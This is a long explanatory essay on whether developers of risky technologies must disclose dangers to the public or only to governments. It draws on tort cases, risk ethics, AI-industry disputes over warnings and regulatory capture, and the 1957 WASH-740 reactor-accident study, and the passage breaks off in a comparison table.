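# Whether developers of powerful technologies must disclose risks to the public, and how that compares with telling governments

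## What a duty to disclose risks is and to whom it is owed

A duty to disclose risks is an obligation to tell others about a danger one has created or knows about. Lawyers usually call it a duty to warn. It matters especially for powerful technologies such as nuclear reactors, engineered microbes and advanced artificial intelligence, because the developer (the company, laboratory, agency or research group that builds or operates the technology) often learns of a danger before anyone else can. The developer can make the risk known to anyone (public disclosure), report it to officials who keep all or most of it confidential (government-only disclosure), or stay silent.

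Suppose a company runs a chemical plant at the edge of a town. In January one of its engineers finds that a relief valve on the largest storage tank can freeze shut. If that happened while the tank was filling, the tank could rupture, and a toxic cloud would reach the nearest streets within minutes. A replacement valve will take four months to arrive.

The operator has to decide how much to tell the families on those streets, the whole town, the safety inspectorate and the police, if it tells them at all. It could say only that a risk exists. It could also say how large the risk is, giving a probability and a map of the streets in the path of the cloud, or explain how the fault works, including the valve model and the temperature at which it sticks. The families need the map but have little use for the model number. Engineers at other plants with the same valve need the model number, but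 it could also help a saboteur.

The usual name for that last difficulty is "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines it as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or helps someone cause it. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are the obvious example, but a general idea can be hazardous without any details, and so can drawing attention to something already published. For example, a saboteur who learns only that the plant has a dangerous fault knows where to start looking.

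The third question is when to disclose. The operator could speak in January or wait until the new valve is in place in May. It could also use staged disclosure, telling the inspectorate and the fire brigade at once and the town in May, on a plan fixed beforehand. Timing changes the answers to the other two questions. After the repair, a full account of the fault is harmless at this plant, though perhaps not at others, but residents who first hear of it in May will have spent the winter near a danger they might have chosen to avoid.

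### Moral, legal and voluntary duties

Whether the operator *must* tell anyone depends on whether the duty is moral or legal. A moral duty rests on reasons, such as that people should not have to bear a danger someone else is hiding from them. A legal duty exists where a court or statute attaches a consequence to silence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California wrote that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature". Rather, they express the conclusion that people who fail in them should be liable for the damage.

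Legal and moral duties to warn can differ widely. Under the traditional common law, a person who learns that someone else is about to hurt a stranger generally has no legal duty to warn the stranger, even when the moral duty is clear. A developer is in a worse legal position than that bystander because its own activity creates the danger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that anyone who runs a risky activity owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably endangers, even without a contract.

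A voluntary commitment is a promise that the developer can rewrite. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended the account of a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations. Its staff debated telling the police but decided against it because the conversations did not meet the company's own threshold, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The following February the user killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, treats the legal position after such a decision as largely unsettled.

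Courts tend to treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as good evidence of negligence, so juries may come to expect all developers to follow a practice that most have adopted voluntarily. Legislatures can also require developers to report particular risks to a named agency, as they have in US chemical law and several recent AI laws.

### The ordinary duty to warn

In the United States, most duties to warn come from tort law, the civil law that lets injured people sue those who harmed them. Judges make most of it, state by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which are not binding unless a court adopts them.

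Section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers warnings at the time of sale. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. For example, a chainsaw with no manufacturing flaws can still be defective if its manual doesn't include a warning about kickback.

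Section 10 deals with the seller who learns of the danger later, when the product is already in people's sheds and kitchens. The scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, called the post-sale warning a "monster duty" because it has no natural end, as Law Journal Newsletters (2003) reported. They fenced it in with four conditions, and an injured person has to establish all of them:

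- The seller is aware of a substantial danger in the product, or would be if it took reasonable care.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) shows how much these conditions exclude. In 1988, John Lewis lost four fingers to a snow blower that Ariens had sold in 1966 and that he had bought from a friend's sister in 1982. Studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described accidents with such machines, and the trial judge held that Ariens should have warned Lewis about them. The high court adopted section 10 as Massachusetts law but ruled against Lewis because second-hand buyers like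 him were a group "too diffuse and too large" for the manufacturer to identify. The lower appeals court had said in passing that some danger might be so urgent, and might threaten so many people, that a manufacturer would have to reach second-hand owners through the internet and the press. That remark did not affect the outcome, but it is about as close as this line of cases comes to a duty of public disclosure.

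### Warning a victim, and warning a neighborhood

*Tarasoff* concerned a danger from a person. According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar killed her that October.

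The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The therapists had told officials, but the court still let the parents sue because the therapists knew that Poddar was at large and had left Tatiana unaware of the danger. It found that the police, who had received the psychologist's report, had no duty to warn her because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. A report to the authorities could therefore leave the information with people who had no duty to pass it on.

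Justice Mosk, who agreed only in part, doubted that the therapists should have been required to do more than call the police. Professional bodies objected that therapists predict violence poorly and tend to overpredict it. The majority answered that the lives warnings might save justified some unnecessary warnings. California later put the rule into a statute, and therapists there now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit but do not require therapists to disclose, and four that recognize neither rule.

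In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), four years after *Tarasoff*, the Supreme Court of California refused to extend the duty to warn to a whole neighborhood. The county had released a juvenile offender into his mother's custody, knowing that he had threatened to kill an unspecified young child living nearby. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had owed no warning to the local parents, the police or the mother. It reasoned that California had some 315,000 people on probation, and that general warnings about dangerous offenders would be so frequent that they would lose their effect on parents who already locked their doors. It also reasoned that warning the police would ordinarily achieve little unless the police had a duty to act on the warning.

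Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that the county owed care to every foreseeable victim, and that whether it could identify the victim affected only which precaution it should take. If warning the whole neighborhood was pointless, the county should have told the mother, who could have watched her son. His reading is more useful for technological risks than the majority's because it treats a public warning as one precaution among several. Someone with a good reason not to warn the public may still have to warn particular people.

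### When telling an intermediary is enough

For prescription drugs and many medical devices, American courts apply the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. The physician must then tell the patient what they need to know to make an informed choice. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), a case about electroconvulsive therapy, the Supreme Court of California restated the reasons for the rule. Patients cannot easily evaluate highly technical information and may endanger themselves by reacting to it without help, whereas a doctor can weigh it against the particular patient's needs. If the manufacturer warns the doctor properly and the doctor doesn't pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor.

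This looks like a model for telling governments instead of the public, and vaccine makers have tested its limits in court. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Wyeth's oral polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes. About two weeks later Anita had paralytic polio, which a jury traced to the live virus in the vaccine. Wyeth had enclosed a warning with every vial it shipped to the state health department. The nurse had read the enclosed directions, but nurses at the clinic did not pass the warnings on to families. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Wyeth had breached its duty because no doctor had weighed the risk for this child and Wyeth had good reason to know that clinics handed out the vaccine in assembly-line fashion. Wyeth therefore had to warn the family itself or make sure the health department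 did.

Merck agreed to sell a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) only after the agency promised by contract either to have a physician make an individual judgment about each patient or to take all appropriate steps to give families a meaningful warning in language they could understand. The CDC wrote an information sheet and required local health departments to distribute it. One Philadelphia mother said she never received it, and her daughter later developed a fatal brain disease. In *Mazur v. Merck & Co., Inc* (1992), the Third Circuit still held that Merck had met its duty of reasonable care by securing a binding promise from the CDC.

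Read together, the vaccine cases allow a developer to discharge its duty to exposed people by telling a government agency, but only if the agency has undertaken to tell them. Most government-only disclosure does not meet that condition. A confidential report to an agency that will keep it confidential is closer to what Wyeth did than to what Merck did. The analogy is limited because a vaccine recipient can choose whether to have a particular injection, while the neighbor of a reactor or a laboratory usually has no such choice.

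### Why a risk to everybody fits these rules badly

The chemical plant is a fairly easy case for tort law, because the operator knows which residents are at risk and they can rehearse what to do when the siren sounds. The case is harder for a laboratory that discovers how to make a virus spread more easily, or an AI company whose model turns out to be good at breaking into computers. Section 10 requires that the seller be able to identify the people to warn and that they be able to act on the warning. Here everyone is exposed, so there is no specific group to warn, and a single household can do very little about an engineered pandemic.

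Lior finds the same gap in applying *Tarasoff* to chatbots, where a user may talk about violence without naming a target and a company would be screening millions of people. A broad duty could push AI companies to surveil their users. Companies might also stop looking, in the hope that ignorance would free them of the duty, although Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness.

Tort law also acts only after an injury, and the injured person has to trace the harm to the developer and sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider it unfair or undesirable, and no company can pay more than it has, so the threat of damages weakens when the possible harm is largest. Harms to society, such as election interference,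 may not cause anyone the kind of physical injury or property damage on which these suits depend.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fear of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating poorly understood risks and from disclosing what they find, while society relies heavily on them to find those risks. A duty to disclose known risks therefore needs a companion duty to investigate. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with officials or neutral experts empowered to check that developers are looking for risks. The argument does not show that liability does more harm than good, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best of the available tort rules.

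### What each recipient can do with a warning

Because tort law offers so little guidance, legislators and developers largely decide who should be told about risks, and they should base that decision on what the recipient is able to do.

People exposed to the danger can protect themselves, if protection exists. The families near the plant can learn the evacuation route, move away, refuse to sell the company more land or go to court. They also know things the operator may not, such as which neighbor cannot climb stairs. But they mostly cannot inspect the valve or order the tank drained.

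The general public includes people whom the tank does not endanger but who can still use the information. Engineers can check the operator's calculations, journalists can ask why the part takes four months, and voters can demand stricter rules. The public also includes anyone who might exploit the fault, and any public disclosure reaches them too.

A safety regulator can send inspectors, set standards and, where the law allows, shut down a plant. It can also warn other sites that use the same valve without telling the public. But van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators of advanced AI to know considerably less than the companies they oversee, and they warn of industry capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. If only the regulator has the risk report, it can keep the report secret and take no action, and outsiders will have trouble noticing.

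Security agencies, such as the police and the intelligence services, can guard the site, look for people who plan to attack it and handle the dangerous details of the mechanism under secrecy rules. They seldom have authority over how a company designs its tanks. Their secrecy protects those details but may also keep the residents from learning that they live beside a hazard.

A legislature can create and fund the inspectorate, change who is liable for an accident and require operators to publish what they know, though it cannot fix a valve itself. Legislators may need to know how large the risk is and how many plants share it, but they rarely need to know the temperature at which the valve sticks. Without that detail, they can hear the information in a public session, which also informs the town's residents.

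## Arguments for telling the public and for telling only governments

Where the law gives no clear answer, the choice between telling the public and telling only governments depends on moral and practical arguments. Most arguments for telling the public concern what a developer owes the people it endangers, while most arguments for telling only governments concern the effects of releasing the information. The two sides can therefore fail to address each other's arguments, because a developer may owe people a warning that also does harm.

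### A reason for the risk

People have a right, other things being equal, not to have others put them in danger. Anyone who endangers them needs a justification they could accept, and they can't judge that justification if they don't know about the danger, so the developer has to tell them.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to standard risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its severity, adds up the results and compares them with the total benefits. He imagines a polluting industry in Sweden whose benefits to the whole country outweigh the health risks. The standard method approves of it, even though the neighbors bear all the health risks and get only a small share of the money. Hansson thinks the industry must also justify exposing each neighbor to the risks. A regulator who checked only the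 totals would not have that justification.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst identifies who bears the risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, then looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. A developer usually benefits and decides, while people living nearby may only bear the risk.

Contractualist ethics leads to a similar conclusion. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. When applying this to risk, some contractualists compare everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, while others consider the complaint of the person who ends up hurt. Either way, the test depends on what people *could* reasonably reject, so a developer might apply it for them without telling anyone. But the developer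 has a stake in the answer and lacks facts that only the neighbors know. The contractualist argument for disclosure therefore depends on a claim about the developer's bias and ignorance as well as a claim about rights.

Hansson himself raises the main objection, that nobody can get consent from everyone. If each person had a veto, any resident could stop a neighbor from driving and the neighbor could stop the resident from burning coal, creating "a society of stalemates". Unlike a patient declining a vaccine, one resident cannot decline a storage tank that the rest of the town accepts. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, concluded that informed consent is the wrong model for decisions that affect a group collectively.

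Hansson replaces consent with fairness. Nobody should bear a risk unless it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking ...". Drivers endanger one another, but all of them gain from being able to drive. Without the word "equitable", the rule would permit a society in which a lower class did all the dangerous work and was only marginally better off than outside it. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and does not derive a duty to disclose from it. But people can hardly tell whether they are being treated fairly if some of the risks are secret. The developer therefore has to tell people about the risks and answer their objections, but does not need each person's permission.

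The duty also needs a lower limit, since warnings about every small danger would be as useless as the general warnings that the California court rejected in *Thompson*. Hansson reports that the risks of death most often proposed as negligible are one in 100,000 and one in a million. He adds that these figures only describe what people seem to accept, and that theories of rights offer no principled way to set the limit.

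### Power that can be defended openly

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the action's purpose. Suppose the plant operator's principle is "we will keep filling the tank and say nothing, because the town would stop us". Announcing this would ruin the plan, so the principle fails Kant's test. The operator could safely announce the principle "we will tell residents how to evacuate, but keep the valve's model number from saboteurs".

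The argument for public disclosure is that people with power over others must act on grounds they can state openly, and that a developer whose product could kill its neighbors has such power. Under Kant's version of this test, a plan that has to be kept secret is unjust. He recognized that passing the test does not make a plan just, because a ruler strong enough to ignore all opposition can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

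The philosopher Sissela Bok argues in *Secrets* (1982) that people who hold power over others must justify keeping secrets from them, because secrecy helps the powerful escape accountability. This applies to governments as much as to companies. Bok does not think secrecy is wrong in itself, and holds that secrets, unlike lies, do not always need a justification.

A defender of government-only disclosure can answer that the rule "report grave dangers to officials in confidence" passes Kant's test because it would still work if everyone knew about it. Intelligence services, for example, still function even though everyone knows they keep secrets. This is a good objection, but it only supports secrecy under a public policy that sets out which risks are confidential, who decides, and when the secrecy ends.

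Recent practice in AI falls short of that. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described companies and US officials making decisions about AI models through improvised channels. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already close to the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos model because large banks planned to use it. Few outsiders would have known to ask the Treasury about AI safety.

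### Officials who do not act

One argument for telling the public as well as governments is that a warning reduces a danger only if somebody acts on it, and officials may not. They may be too close to the industry, have conflicting goals or be slow. Outsiders can hardly notice when officials ignore a confidential report, but if the public also knows about the risk, it can monitor how officials respond.

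Some evidence suggests that AI companies are trying hard to influence officials. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of US federal lobbyists were working on AI. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were also spending money on politics to shape AI rules. Lobbying does not prove capture, since critics of the industry lobby too.

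Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster provides better evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious safety problems persist while everyone complied with the formal procedures. Officials can also miss things without any conflict of interest. For example, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*).

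The experts may also be wrong, and Hansson argues that for a non-expert this possibility may be the largest part of the risk. A developer's risk estimate that only the regulator has checked does little to settle that worry.

A court, a legislative committee or a panel of outside scientists could check on the regulator in place of the public, without alerting saboteurs. That may be the best arrangement for dangerous technical details. But these bodies know only what the developer or the agency sends them, and secrecy rules may stop them from speaking out. They also miss information from people nobody thought to consult. The case for relying on these bodies does not justify hiding the existence or size of a risk from the public.

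### Details that help someone cause harm

One argument for telling only governments is based on information hazards. Describing some dangers comes close to explaining how to create them, and nobody can take a public description back. Officials can use such information to prepare defenses without spreading it, so on this argument the developer should tell only them. However, Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" does not settle who should receive the information.

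Koepsell (2009) argues in *On Genies and Bottles* that scientists share moral responsibility for the dangerous uses of their discoveries, and asks whether they have a duty of restraint. In one of his examples, Australian researchers genetically altered the mousepox virus and found that the new version killed vaccinated mice. They reported the result at a conference and in a journal, and US military researchers soon saw what it might imply for smallpox. The general idea was hazardous, so leaving out the laboratory methods would not have removed the whole problem.

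The risk that someone will publish dangerous information grows with the number of people who can publish it. Suppose five laboratories independently find the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to defer to a shared decision instead of trusting its own judgment.

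Governments can also misuse information. After smallpox was eradicated, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen stocks of the virus for research. Koepsell cites evidence, including statements by the former Russian president Boris Yeltsin, that the Soviet Union then produced the virus in bulk as a weapon. Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that developers should choose a civilian agency and give it only the detail it needs. That advice is sensible, but it weakens the claim that information is safe once the state has it.

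The argument for telling only governments is strongest for information about how to cause harm, and weaker for the fact that a danger exists. A plant operator, for example, can warn the public about a danger without explaining how to exploit it. The mousepox research shows that this is not always possible, but it does not show how common such cases are.

### Powers that only officials have

A developer should report a danger to whoever can remove it. That usually means officials, who can compel action and compare a developer's report with classified intelligence. The public can do neither, so it seems to gain little from the same report.

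Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a detailed disclosure scheme for AI. Developers would tell only governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power and data involved. They would share their findings about risks and safeguards with governments, other participating developers and vetted independent experts. Neither kind of information would go to the general public.

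Kolt and colleagues also say that officials must be able to keep the information secure, understand it, and act impartially, and must have the authority and resources to respond. They describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments still have to develop. The argument fails wherever one of these abilities is missing. An agency that understands a report but has no power to order a response is in much the same position as the campus police in *Tarasoff*.

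Telling the public does not take these powers away from officials, and it may push them to act. Publicity can occasionally hinder them, for instance by tipping off a suspect or spoiling talks with a foreign government. Those are reasons to tell officials first, but telling only officials requires a further reason, such as an information hazard.

### The mandate to alarm people

A public warning can move markets, change votes and frighten people. Elected officials have to answer to voters for such effects, whereas voters did not choose the developer and cannot remove it. So it seems the developer should give its evidence to officials and let them decide what to tell the public.

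Few people defend the whole argument for telling only governments, but several have defended parts of it. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that industry should never write the rules, just as players in a sport do not referee. He was discussing who should regulate, and did not recommend withholding risks from the public. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for turning Americans against AI and adding to opposition to data centers. Amodei replied that the public's distrust came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport described messages from people whom the companies' warnings had made miserable.

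But silence also has political effects. A company that decides what voters may know takes more power than one that tells them and lets others decide what to do. Officials may also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the US government said little about AI and jobs because it worried about losing ground to China or "spooking workers".

In *Import AI 431* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the democratic case for telling the public. He argues that people outside the industry deserve a vote on AI, and that companies should share their worries with far more of them and then listen. The mandate argument still has some force as a limit on *how* developers warn the public. They should state their evidence and their doubts, because premature alarm is itself harmful.

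### Warnings that benefit the company

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He expected critics to call this hype, and said they should ask what would happen if the warnings were right.

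That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded to a post by Clark by saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. The reasoning is that rules cost money to follow and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones, so a large company can weaken its competitors by frightening the public into demanding rules.

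Sacks has repeated this accusation. In September 2026 he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new concern about AI, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Amodei later proposed outside audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Sacks called these proposals regulatory capture too (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

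Newport made a broader complaint, telling Amanpour and Company that "doom trolling" makes a company's technology seem more important and helps the company recruit engineers. He mentioned regulatory capture as another possible motive, but thought the main explanation was that people in Silicon Valley routinely talk this way. The marketing theory fits some warnings better than others. Telling employers that AI will soon do half of all junior office work is also a sales pitch, whereas a chemical company doesn't attract customers by warning that its tank might rupture.

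Even if a developer were proven to have a selfish motive for a warning, the warning could still be true, just as companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warning people about real fires. Motive matters most when outsiders have to take the developer's word, and much less when they can check the evidence. In his speech, Clark urged the public to force companies like his to publish their data, which would help outsiders check.

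One kind of evidence that could help separate duty from self-interest is who would pay for the rules a company wants. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process requires, while startups would struggle. But Kahn reported that Amodei told his critics that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or apply only to the most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described a Massachusetts bill, backed by Anthropic, that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

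A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask for public reports on its own dangerous models. But according to the same article, companies with closed models stand to benefit from tighter scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Exempting small companies does not remove that advantage. A good test would compare how much a proposed law would burden each competitor, including those that release open models.

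Private statements are also useful evidence. Sacks would have a strong case if executives warned the public while reassuring their investors and each other. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In 2025 Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same fear about jobs as Amodei. Internal risk assessments and board papers would be more convincing than conversations with journalists.

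The timing looks worse for the companies. Newport observed that they softened their warnings about jobs in spring 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, likewise described Amodei as changing the narrative in May 2026. But by Newport's account, the companies then began warning that self-improving AI might escape human control, which seems unlikely to calm investors.

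Sacks has proposed his own test of the companies' sincerity. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks challenged them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and to be held accountable through product liability instead of an approval system. A company that did this would prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice. One that refused might be insincere, or it might believe that less careful rivals would overtake it.

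Mixed motives are the most plausible explanation on the present evidence. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill needs some explanation beyond capture, and duty alone does not explain the change of tone about jobs. Telling only governments would make the dispute harder to settle, because competitors and critics could not examine what a company had told officials.

### When rivals stay silent

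Suppose two companies make the valve that freezes shut. If only one warns its customers, it loses $10 million in orders to the other. If both warn, customers have no other supplier, and each company loses only $1 million. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by keeping quiet, at least until an accident leads to lawsuits. A law that requires both to warn would reduce a company's loss for warning its customers from $10 million to $1 million.

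This might lead a developer to stay silent, but it does not excuse the silence, because the people beside the tank are in the same danger whether or not the other manufacturer is honest. US negligence law is similar. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The owner was liable even though most tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Newport makes the same point about AI companies that invoke China, saying that no principle of consumer safety lets a company sell a harmful product because another country is selling one.

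*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. A company that pauses may hand the lead to a competitor. But warning people usually sets a company back far less than pausing does, so the risk of falling behind does not automatically excuse a company from warning them.

Silence is easiest to justify when a warning would increase the danger by driving customers from a careful developer to a careless one that says nothing. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." Even then, the careful developer can explain that the whole industry shares the risk and push for a rule that covers every developer.

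Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from others. That gives companies a reason to contribute, but only while the information stays within the group. Once a developer publishes its findings, rivals that contribute nothing can read them too. A legal requirement avoids this problem by making every company disclose.

### What each argument predicts

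Historical cases can test the factual claims in these arguments, but not the claim that people have a right to know about the risks they bear, since that right would hold even if knowing changed nothing. The most useful cases are those in which only officials were warned, because supporters of accountability and supporters of official power expect opposite results from them. The record is probably biased against secrecy, because dangers that officials quietly fixed leave fewer traces than dangers that became scandals.

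| Argument | What its supporters should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification and consent | People who learn of a risk protect themselves, bargain over it or knowingly accept it | They can do nothing with the warning |
| Publicity | Opened files show that the reasons for secrecy were cost, embarrassment or fear of opposition | The files show a real security reason, under a policy that was already public |
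| Accountability | Officials leave a risk uncorrected until outsiders find out | Officials act promptly on confidential reports |
| Information hazards | Someone uses published details to cause harm, or tries to | Misuse never follows, or a general warning works without the details |
| Official powers | Confidential reports lead to inspections, orders and repairs | Officials lack the authority or the will to act |
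| Mandate | Public warnings cause panic or expensive overreactions | People respond calmly and improve the rules |
| Self-interested warnings | Developers warn when rules would hurt rivals more, and stop when warnings cost them sales | Developers publish evidence that damages their own business |
| Silent rivals | A developer that warns alone loses business, and others speak only when the law requires it | Others follow its example without a law |

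## Nuclear power: accident estimates that only officials saw

American reactor policy in the 1950s and 1960s is a hard test for the view that developers need only tell officials. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The AEC answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, eighteen senators and representatives whose advice on nuclear matters Congress usually followed with little debate. The committee was as eager as the AEC for private companies to build reactors. The officials who received AEC scientists' estimates of what a reactor accident could do therefore had a strong interest in how the public would react to them.

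### The 1957 study and the liability cap

Companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million in cover per plant, far more than they had ever offered for any other hazard, but a severe accident could cost much more. Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Melvin Price proposed that the government add $500 million. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, calls that sum "rather arbitrary". James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested it as a compromise between unlimited cover and what Congress would tolerate.

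In 1956 Anderson asked the AEC how much damage a runaway reactor could cause. The AEC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract to the agency. The result was the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

The Brookhaven scientists imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts of electrical output, about 30 miles from a major city, that had been running for 180 days. In their mildest case, the radioactive material left the reactor core but stayed inside the sealed containment building around the reactor, and probably hurt nobody outside. In their worst case, half of the material escaped into the air. Depending mainly on the weather, this release could kill between 0 and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and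 about $7 billion in property damage.

They had much less evidence for estimating how likely such an accident was. Some of the experts they asked refused to give a number. Those who agreed put the chance of the worst kind of accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. According to *Licensing Reform and Price-Anderson*, a chapter of George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, the study stressed that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

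The scientists still used the most pessimistic figure to put the danger in proportion. With 100 reactors running, it implies one such accident every thousand years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year nationwide, or about a one in 50 million chance of a given person dying this way in a given year. The equivalent figure for car accidents was one in 5,000. But a national average doesn't show the difference in risk between people downwind of a reactor and people hundreds of miles away, which is Hansson's complaint about standard risk analysis.

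The AEC published WASH-740, and President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The act capped the money available after an accident at $560 million, including both private insurance and the government's share. Victims who needed more would have to ask Congress. In Brookhaven's worst case, the fund would have covered 8% of the property damage, even if none of the money went to the injured or the families of the dead.

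The Joint Committee had approved a nearly identical bill in 1956, before the study existed, and Walker judges that the study had only a slight effect on the debate. General Electric probably had more effect, as one of its managers told the committee that the company would stop work on a large plant in Illinois if the bill failed. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, carries an account in which the AEC used the study to rush the act through. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, did tell the committee that the study showed why the law was needed.

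Publication of Brookhaven's figures helped Chet Holifield, a California congressman and the only member of the Joint Committee who opposed the bill. He used them to argue that the government could end up owing billions of dollars, and he also wanted reactors kept in isolated places. The House struggled to keep a quorum during the debate and passed the bill on a voice vote. At Anderson's insistence, the law also required the AEC to publish the reports of its reactor safety committee and to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC had resisted both changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

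### The update

The Price-Anderson Act covered only plants that the AEC licensed before August 1967. When the agency asked Congress in 1964 to clarify that deadline, the coal industry asked why taxpayers should insure reactors that were supposed to be so safe. At a hearing on the question, Holifield asked Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study before seeking an extension, and Ramey said it would.

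Some AEC officials expected the new study to be more reassuring, because engineers had learned a great deal about reactors since 1957 and had added safety systems. But reactors had also grown, and a larger reactor holds more radioactive material. Kenneth Downes, who had directed the first study, assumed a 1,000-megawatt plant in which the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. He told the AEC that such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and that he knew of no data that would substantially lower the estimate of possible damage.

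| | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
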